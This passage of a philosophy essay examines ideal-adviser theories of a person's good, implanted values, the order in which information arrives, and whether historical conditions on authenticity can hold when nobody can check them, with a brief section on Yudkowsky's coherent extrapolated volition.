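However, Nadia-Plus is advising the actual Nadia, who still has the devotion and will be restless and unhappy away from the nursery. If Nadia-Plus takes this into account, the implanted value still affects her advice, as a fact about the person she is advising. If she has to ignore it, her advice is for a Nadia without the devotion, who doesn't exist. Similarly, an adviser who had to ignore Nadia's love of gardening would have no reason to recommend gardening to her, even though she enjoys it every weekend.

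The repair also makes the account depend on a theory of how values are properly acquired, which would have to cover a child's first values and set a limit on acceptable interference. When the interference was as thorough as in Beth's case, removing its results could leave an ideal self with too few values to give any advice about how to spend her life.

A defender can point out that desire theories have never had to count every desire. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes them as identifying well-being with the satisfaction of all or some of a person's desires. But he adds that they appeal to us partly because getting what we want matters to us. It matters to Nadia that the nursery thrives, whatever caused her to care, so a theory that excludes this desire loses some of that appeal.

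Shemmer considers a different restriction, which protects a person's autonomy without requiring any particular history. The adviser may not give advice that the actual person could not reasonably accept even in principle. This can keep out values that a person would gain only by being idealized, as when an ideal self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts allow but don't require, and then wants his actual self to follow him. But it doesn't keep out values that somebody has already implanted, since Nadia would gladly accept the advice to keep working.

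The other response is to accept the result. Railton concedes that some people may need unappealing things to flourish. He would rather criticise such things as immoral or ugly than deny that they could ever be good for anyone. If we treat Nadia's devotion the same way, her evenings at the nursery are now good for her, and our objection is to what her employer did.

The employer can truthfully say that the unpaid work is good for Nadia, but he can't justify giving her the drug by pointing to interests that he created. Railton relates what is good for a person to a particular time. Before the drug, a fully informed Nadia would probably have wanted herself to refuse it, so the employer acted against her good when he gave it to her.

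Accepting implanted values is harder to defend in extreme cases. If the patient in Forrester's desire machine would still want everything that happens to her with full information, the formula implies that her life is going extremely well. A defender could deny this by adopting Forrester's standard of what is fitting to want, but would then have to give up Harsanyi's principle.

For ordinary cases like Nadia's, accepting the implanted value is still the better choice. This respects what her life is like now without implying that she governs herself when she acts on the devotion. A historical condition on authenticity can still imply that she doesn't.

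### The order in which the facts arrive

Both repairs assume that there is one thing a fully informed Nadia would want. Even setting aside the objection that nobody could be fully informed about every life open to her, that assumption may be false, because what she ends up wanting may depend on which facts she learns first.

Railton suggests that we could work out what A+ wants by imagining a series of small changes in what A believes. We already know, for example, that Lonnie would no longer want to act on his craving if he learned what milk would do to him. But a series of such changes leads to a single result only if their order makes no significant difference, and Railton calls this a big "if".

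Suppose Nadia learns about the drug first, while she still misses her friends. She feels used, and when she later pictures spending years among the seedlings, the idea doesn't appeal to her. If she pictures those years first, her devotion may deepen until the drug seems like a stroke of luck. In either order she ends up knowing the same facts about her choices, but she wants different things.

Sobel describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, in case the taste of toothpaste spoils the first one. This works because an aftertaste fades and leaves her preferences as they were. But what Nadia learns first may permanently change how she responds to everything she learns later. Averaging over many orders wouldn't solve this problem. If half of them produced a Nadia-Plus who recommended the nursery and half produced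 one who recommended her friends, we still wouldn't know which one to listen to.

Brandt's requirement that people consider the facts repeatedly may help a little, since Nadia would return to the facts she considered last. But if the first round had ended her devotion, later rounds would test the desires of someone who no longer had it.

Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case, he says, several alternatives would be equally good for A. This doesn't apply to Nadia, because each version of Nadia-Plus has a definite preference. Railton also observes that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. So if the description of A+ settles everything A+ believes, which he calls another big "if", it may largely settle what A+ wants too. The two versions of Nadia-Plus could then hardly disagree about the nursery, although people who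 agree about the facts of a job can still differ over whether they want it.

If order does matter, an ideal-adviser account must specify which route to full information is the right one. One version of Nadia-Plus would have authority over Nadia and the other would not, although both know the same facts about her choices. Requiring a particular route would be a historical condition on the adviser, even if there were none on Nadia herself.

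## Whether ideal-adviser accounts say what is good or how to find out

Nobody can ask Nadia-Plus how Nadia should spend her evenings. Whether this is a fault in ideal-adviser accounts depends on what philosophers want the accounts to do.

### What makes a claim true and how people check it

A banknote is genuine if the central bank issued it. The fact that the bank issued the note is the truthmaker for the claim that the note is genuine. It makes the claim true whether or not anyone can detect it. A shopkeeper who holds the note up to the light to look for a watermark is using a discovery procedure, a method for finding out whether the claim is true. A perfect forgery would pass this and every other check but would still be a forgery. A manual that told shopkeepers to accept only notes they had seen leave the bank would be useless, but that is no reason to doubt that coming from the bank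 makes a note genuine.

R. Eugene Bales used a distinction of this kind to defend act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences. Critics had argued that the theory is unacceptable because trying to apply it leads to practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. A lifeguard who stopped to compare the consequences of every possible rescue would let the swimmer drown. A utilitarian can therefore tell her to rely on her training and still hold that her rescue is right because of its consequences.

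Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, associates this distinction between a standard and a decision procedure with Railton, among others. So it is natural to read Railton's account of a person's good as a standard too, one that people need not consult when they choose.

Bales's defence shows that a fact could make an act right even if nobody could discover it, but it assumes that there is such a fact. If there were no truth about which rescue would have the best consequences, the distinction would not help the utilitarian.

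### What ideal-adviser theorists offer

Most ideal-adviser theorists are trying to say what makes something good for a person, rather than just how to find out. Sobel writes that on a subjective account of well-being, the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" the truth about what is good for a person. crazy88 and a co-author likewise describe these theorists as trying to define "what it is for something to be of value for an agent".

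*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) examines the view that something is valuable relative to a person "if and only if, and because" some idealized version of her would have a certain attitude towards it. The word "because" means that the attitude explains the value. Someone who thinks that value is independent of everybody's wishes could accept the rest of the definition if she also believed that fully informed people never fail to notice what is valuable, since she would then treat the adviser's wishes as an infallible sign of value.

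Brandt's account looks more like a procedure, since the woman who dislikes dogs could actually undergo his cognitive psychotherapy. But he also defines a rational desire by what the treatment would do, so her aversion is rational or irrational even if she never undergoes it.

The complaint that nobody can consult the adviser therefore does not refute these accounts of what makes things good. Clear fluids would have been good for Lonnie even if nobody had ever understood dehydration. The complaint does show that the accounts give him little help in choosing a drink, but he can ask a pharmacist for that help.

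### Comparing lives from the inside

In the mid-1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a deeper doubt about whether there could be an ideal adviser at all. According to crazy88 and the co-author, Sobel's objections build on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. In Sobel's example, an adviser could not learn what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like by trying them all, because only one of them could be the first.

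Clara's choice raises the same problem. Having made a promise that she cannot take back is part of what life in the community is like. An adviser does not make that promise if she takes the vow knowing that she will try life as a surgeon next.

Sobel considers several ways the adviser might learn about a person's possible lives. She could study descriptions of them, but if his first claim is right, she could not learn from any description what some of them are like. She could live them one after another, but she would remember the earlier lives while living the later ones. Sobel thinks the most plausible model is a third, in which the adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. Because she would not remember her earlier lives, this adviser could take Clara's vow sincerely.

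Sobel's objections to this model concern what happens when the memories return. The adviser would remember fifty years of prayer as someone who also remembers fifty years in which prayer meant nothing to her. Remembering the convent from that standpoint may be so unlike living there that she can't judge how good that life was. The process might also drive her insane. A theorist could stipulate a mind strong enough to withstand it, but any such mind might be too different from Clara's to set a standard for her.

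Two of Sobel's other objections don't depend on amnesia. First, Clara's idealized outlook will change as her actual outlook does, so she has many advisers, who may disagree. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one adviser's preferences against another's. Second, an adviser used to perfect knowledge might see Clara's life as most of us would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. This judgment would reflect the contrast with the adviser's own condition rather than how well Clara's life is going.

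Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's general diagnosis that the limitations ideal-adviser accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a vow matters to Clara partly because she has only one life to give, and a being who could live all her possible lives would lack that reason to care about it.

### Rosati's two arguments

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these accounts as a "birds-eye point of view", which would include every point of view a person would have in her different possible lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, explains why Rosati thinks no such standpoint is possible. A person can choose between licorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different sort of person, but if she chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity, she is choosing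 which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, she would already need to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no independent personality left with which to prefer either.

Elster's worry that people raised alternately in town and country would have less character is a mild version of this one.

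Rosati's other argument is that even if the adviser is possible, a person may have no reason to listen to her. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. To know fully what this is like for them, her adviser must feel empathy, and may then want her to stop. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of her would want. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it.

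The comparison is a little unfair to Railton, whose adviser must take the actual person's tastes into account and so would not recommend a pie she would dislike. The argument is stronger when the adviser's new sensitivity changes what he wants for her own sake, since her present concerns may not support that change at all.

Rosati also objects that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals can be among a person's motives. If the blunt woman admires kindness, her adviser's concern for her friends may build on something she already cares about. But this reply gives her no reason to listen to her adviser if she doesn't admire kindness.

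Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that the adviser is hard to imagine, but not that such a being is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know about a person's options. A theorist could instead require only the information the person can take in. The adviser would then not have to appreciate every life, but the person may currently be unable to understand some of what makes a life good or bad for her.

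The objections are also much stronger for some choices than for others. Lonnie-Plus only has to compare two afternoons, and neither drink would make Lonnie a different sort of person. Clara's adviser would have to compare two lives that would each give her a different character. So even if Sobel and Rosati are right about Clara, there can still be a fact about what Lonnie's adviser would want.

### A vague standard for a vague subject

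Defenders can also concede that the theory leaves some comparisons unsettled without giving it up, because a person's good may be vague in the way baldness is. Some people are definitely bald and others definitely aren't, but no exact number of hairs separates the two groups, and a theory of baldness that drew an exact line would be worse for it.

Suppose ten equally acceptable ways of informing Clara produce ten advisers. All ten rank the community above a lifetime of addiction, but six rank it above teaching and four below. A defender can say that the community is definitely better for Clara than addiction, and that neither the community nor teaching is definitely better than the other. The majority of six doesn't settle which of those two is better, because describing the ways of informing her more finely could change the count.

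Carlsmith makes a similar point about his own possible idealized selves. They may disagree about much, but almost none would want to spend his life eating bricks. Eating bricks would therefore be a mistake for him, even if no single self has special authority.

This is a good answer to the objection that a person has too many advisers, and also helps with advisers who disagree because they learned the facts in a different order. Nadia may simply have two good ways to spend her evenings. However, crazy88 and the co-author point out a drawback. They think a definition of value has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. A defender of vagueness must reject this requirement and tell Nadia that even complete knowledge would not answer a question she has good reason to ask.

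The appeal to vagueness doesn't help if Rosati is right that nobody could occupy a standpoint for comparing the two lives. Baldness is vague, but some people are clearly bald. If a choice had no possible advisers, there would be no one to agree or disagree about it. The defender would then have to use less informed advisers for that choice and admit that their wishes could be mistaken.

### Why should better information matter?

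Loeb also rejects full-information theories, but traces their appeal to two intuitions. The first is that desires change for the better when people learn more. If a man wants to see somebody hanged and then learns that he has been looking at the defence lawyer instead of the accused, he will lose the desire, and it seems obvious that he has made progress. The second is that people identify more with what moves them than with what they happen to believe, so correcting someone's beliefs doesn't seem to impose anything on her, whereas replacing her desires does.

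Together, these intuitions seem to support a theory on which what is good for a person depends on the desires she would have if her beliefs were corrected. But the example of Nadia's two advisers shows that the corrections can also change which desires remain. A defender of the theory needs a better reason to prefer informed desires than that they feel like progress.

David Enoch made this point in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel discusses in detail. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch would always be right, and a fresh battery couldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, if a person's desires are evidence of what is good for her, it makes sense to improve them with more information. If her desires make things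 good for her, as the subjectivist claims, it is unclear what the information would improve.

In other words, Enoch thinks that the demand for information makes sense as part of a discovery procedure, and that ideal-adviser theorists have put it into the truthmaker without a reason. He considers several reasons they might give:

- Informed desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch replies that many theories could fit the same results, and a theory needs something more in its favour.
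- People already justify their choices by imagining them more fully, as David Lewis observed. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover.
- Perhaps ordinary thinking about value is confused, and philosophers should replace it with something similar that can be defended. Enoch admits that his argument doesn't refute a theorist who says this.

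The last concession matters because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their accounts as revisions of this sort. Enoch's argument therefore applies most strongly to a theorist who claims to describe what people already mean.

Sobel also argues directly that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object, so a theorist who cares about what people want already has a reason to prefer informed desires. A woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart wants the happy marriage she imagines. The marriage she would actually have is not happy, so in one sense she doesn't really want it. The information she lacks is about what the marriage would be like, not how valuable it would be. Asking for an accurate forecast of the marriage doesn't assume that it is good or bad independently of what she wants.

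He adds that Enoch's suspicion of rigging is implausible, because critics usually complain that nobody can know what an ideal adviser would want. Someone who wanted to guarantee certain answers would be unlikely to choose a standard whose answers were so hard to find. This difficulty makes the accounts poor procedures, but it is also some evidence that their defenders weren't working backwards from the results.

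Sobel's answer is convincing about the marriage, but it supports a narrower account than Railton's, in which the adviser knows everything about a person's history. By learning about the drug, Nadia would find out why she loves the nursery, but much of what she learned would have no bearing on what an evening there would be like. On Sobel's reasoning, this information would matter only as far as it changed how she pictured the evening, for instance if she realized that she would be working for a man who had used her. So the best reason for informing the adviser doesn't make history as important as a historicist wants it to be.

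The answer also depends on whether what Sobel, following Sidgwick, calls a "perfect forecast" is possible. Sobel admits that an idealization loses its rationale to the extent that it can't provide one. That makes his earlier objection about first kisses more serious, because it now casts doubt on the reason for wanting an adviser as well as on whether one could exist. He still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible ones available. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, where he starts by observing that theorists who base value on people's responses rarely count every actual response.

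Donald Hubin avoids the problem by using information only to find out what is good. On his view, only what a person actually wants for its own sake counts. If the woman marries and is disappointed, her disappointment is a sign that she never wanted this marriage for its own sake, but it doesn't make that true. Enoch objects that Hubin also has to explain why some actual desires count and others don't. Hubin's view also doesn't help anyone troubled by implanted values, because Nadia actually wants the nursery to thrive for its own sake, so her desire counts.

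### Which idealized self?

Even if ideal-adviser theorists can justify making the adviser better informed, they still have to say which changes count as learning. Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns altruistic readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors in logic. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If full information includes having read the novel, his idealized self is an egoist. After reading it, he would say it had opened his eyes, but now he may think it would brainwash him. Since his idealized self is supposed to determine what is valuable for him, he can't check which description is right by asking whether egoism is correct.

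One test is whether the same method could have persuaded him of anything at all. Carlsmith sees some sense in this, but points out that people also become attached to whichever town they grow up in. A historicist might ask whether the novel bypassed the reader's capacity to assess his values. That may be the right question, but an ideal-adviser theorist who asked it would need the same account of bypassing that Mele needs, and could not use the adviser to avoid the difficulties of historical conditions.

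Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure that produces the idealized self:

1. *Choose it without consulting the person's attitudes.* Full information seems the most neutral choice, but it doesn't settle the order in which she learns things or how she should resolve conflicts among her values. A being with all the facts might also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who rejects a world of happy puppies in favour of one filled with intricate patterns of light, and can't explain why.
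2. *Use the procedure she now favours.* She may be undecided about this too, and some people favour procedures that would keep them ignorant. Ines would probably want to reflect in the way her captors taught her.
3. *Use the procedure her idealized self would favour.* This is circular, and almost any procedure could pass. A competent brainwasher would make his victim grateful for the brainwashing.

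Carlsmith doubts that any of these gives one idealized self complete authority. He also thinks the theory can make people too passive. If a person should do whatever she would do with full information, then once she has that information, asking what she would do doesn't help, because she still has to decide. He allows that accounts based on desire, such as Railton's, can avoid this particular circle, since a desire can arise without a decision.

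Carlsmith himself suggests treating idealized selves as possible advisers and choosing how far to trust each one. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see clearly how his actions affect other people. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He thinks that imagining such an adviser can help us to decide, even though no adviser determines what is good. This reverses the usual defence of ideal-adviser accounts, which is that the adviser determines what is good for us even though we can't consult her.

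### An attempt to compute idealized wishes

One proposal does require working out what idealized people would want. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". The AI would predict how people's wishes would change with such improvements, and act where those wishes agreed.

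crazy88 and the co-author emphasise that this proposal isn't a definition of value. It is a way for an AI to learn what people value, accurately enough to produce a good outcome. An objection that shows only that the method sometimes goes wrong is therefore less serious than it would be for Railton. But the objection that nobody can consult the adviser, which Railton could set aside, now matters a great deal.

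Yudkowsky explains why in a comment on their post. Telling a chess program to make good moves is useless. Programmers need a definition of winning that a computer can apply to a board position. The program could then play perfectly with unlimited computing power and approximate perfect play with limited power. He wants a definition of people's wishes that is useful in the same way. In the simplest case, an AI predicts that a man will drink a glass of bleach because he believes it is water. If the AI can separate what the man wants from what he believes, it can correct the false belief in its model of him, rerun the model, and conclude that he wants water.

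Most cases are harder because, as Yudkowsky accepts, an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy. Nadia's love of the nursery affects what she notices and what she expects an evening there to be like, so it may be impossible to replace her beliefs without changing her wants.

To deal with Sobel's objections, crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing in different ways. These versions would then vote on what to do and could trade votes. No version has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and the votes turn conflicting advice into a decision. But no version would have the experience to compare all the lives. If most ways of developing drove the person mad, most of the members could be mad. The versions might still conclude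 that she would be better off dead, and creating them would raise moral questions if they were conscious.

Starting from different times in a person's life would make the procedure sensitive to history. A parliament for Ines could include versions of her from before the four months, who never went through the drill. But somebody would have to decide how many seats to give them, and that depends on whether the drill makes her present wish count for less. And a computer could simulate the earlier Ines only if enough evidence of her mind at that time survived.

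The proposal also can't be only a procedure for finding out what people value, because calling the procedure accurate assumes that there are facts about what they value. If those facts are about what people's ideal advisers would want, Sobel's and Rosati's doubts apply again. If they are about something else, such as what people actually want for its own sake, the designers need an argument for that account.

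### Can historical conditions be truthmakers?

A historicist can borrow Bales's distinction. If Ines's wish is inauthentic because her captors drilled her, that is true even if nobody can ever find out. Evidence that people misidentify the causes of their own choices doesn't count against this claim, and neither does Ahlin's argument that doctors can't reliably detect authenticity, though both show that a historical condition is hard to apply. Similarly, a perfect forgery doesn't refute the historical condition that a genuine banknote must come from the central bank.

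Historicists have one advantage over ideal-adviser theorists. The four months happened, so the relevant facts clearly exist, whereas nobody has ever been an ideal adviser, and it may be impossible to be one. This advantage is greatest for conditions about actual events, such as Hyun's. Christman's conditions also depend on how a person would have reacted to a process she never noticed, or how she would react now to an accurate account of her past. There may be no definite fact about some of these reactions, just as there may be none about what the adviser would want.

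However, the distinction only removes an objection and doesn't give a reason to accept a historical condition. Someone could claim that a value is authentic only if the person's ancestors also had it, and answer complaints about missing family records by saying that he was offering a truthmaker. He would still need to explain why ancestors matter. Historicists have a better argument than he does in cases such as Beth's, where the philosopher stipulates the history. Such cases can support a historical condition even if we could never apply it to most real people.

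The defence is also unavailable to anyone who holds the evidence view, on which a bad origin is only a sign of some other defect. On that view, history belongs to the discovery procedure, so a history that nobody can find out is useless, and people would do better to look for the other defect directly. Only someone who thinks the bad origin is itself the fault can say that it matters even when hidden. As Nadia's love of gardening suggested, this fault view is more plausible about authenticity than about a person's good or what others must respect, so the appeal to truthmakers mainly protects historical conditions on authenticity.

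### Does a theory have to guide action?

In *Sour grapes*, Elster sets a requirement that seems to count against conditions nobody can check. A theory of justice or social choice, he says, should be "a guide to action", which means that people can use it to make effective choices in most important situations. If a theory counts two options as equally good, the reason should lie in the options and not just in a gap in the theory. His example is a rule that ranks one option above another only if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The rule cannot rank two options when people disagree about which is better, and calling society "indifferent" between them only disguises this.

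A theory can fail to guide action because its content is defective or because people leave behind too little evidence to apply it. Elster's rule has the first problem, since it gives no answer even to someone who knows everybody's preferences. A historical condition may have only the second, since it does give an answer to someone who knows the person's history, but officials seldom know it.

For a government, though, the result may be the same. Suppose a law gave less weight to preferences that arose through adaptation. To choose between a new road and a new school, officials would need to know how thousands of people had come to want one or the other, and, as Elster admits, they would usually lack direct evidence of this. By his own standard, then, a rule requiring officials to sort preferences by their histories would be a bad rule of social choice.

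The condition may still be true as an account of authenticity. Elster's requirement applies to theories meant to help people choose policies. A theory of what makes a value someone's own has a different purpose, just as a theory of what makes a banknote genuine need not help shopkeepers spot fakes. Similarly, an ideal-adviser account that leaves many comparisons unsettled could be right about what is good for people and still be a poor basis for public policy.

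Elster's second requirement is that a theory should not strongly violate our moral intuitions about particular cases. Historical conditions meet this requirement well, as his tranquilliser example showed. The two requirements are in tension, and the way to respect both is to be careful about which decisions we use historical conditions for.

### Using a condition that nobody can check

A historical condition can help explain what is wrong with certain ways of influencing people. The dean lied to Beth and had people tamper with her brain, and both would be wrong on any view. But if her devotion to philosophy is not her own, he also made her live by a value that was not hers. That explains why his act was worse than drugging her to sleep through a weekend, although she would have consented to neither. This can be true even if Beth dies happy without learning what he did.

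The condition can also justify limits on influence before anyone knows whose values it has affected. Inspectors can check whether a group lets its recruits sleep, write to their friends and leave, without finding out which recruits would have joined anyway. An employer may not secretly drug his staff, whatever the drug would make them love. Similarly, laws against forgery target the people who print false notes, and would be worth having even if shopkeepers could never recognise the notes.

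A person's history sometimes comes to light, as when a former captor confesses or a doctor finds a tumour. People who know what would make a value inauthentic then know why the discovery is relevant and what further evidence to look for. Yudkowsky's point about chess, that an exact standard can help people who can only approximate it, applies here. But the standard helps only when they have evidence that correlates with the fact in question. Ines's present state of mind provides no such evidence, because it is the same as Clara's.

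For this reason, the condition can't justify overriding a particular person's wish just because it *might* have a bad origin. Almost everyone's wishes are open to that suspicion, and few people could prove that their histories were clean. Nor can the condition justify discounting the wishes of a whole group because its members live under injustice. Even if most of them have adapted their wishes to it, that doesn't show which of them have, and discounting everyone's wishes would be unfair to those who haven't.
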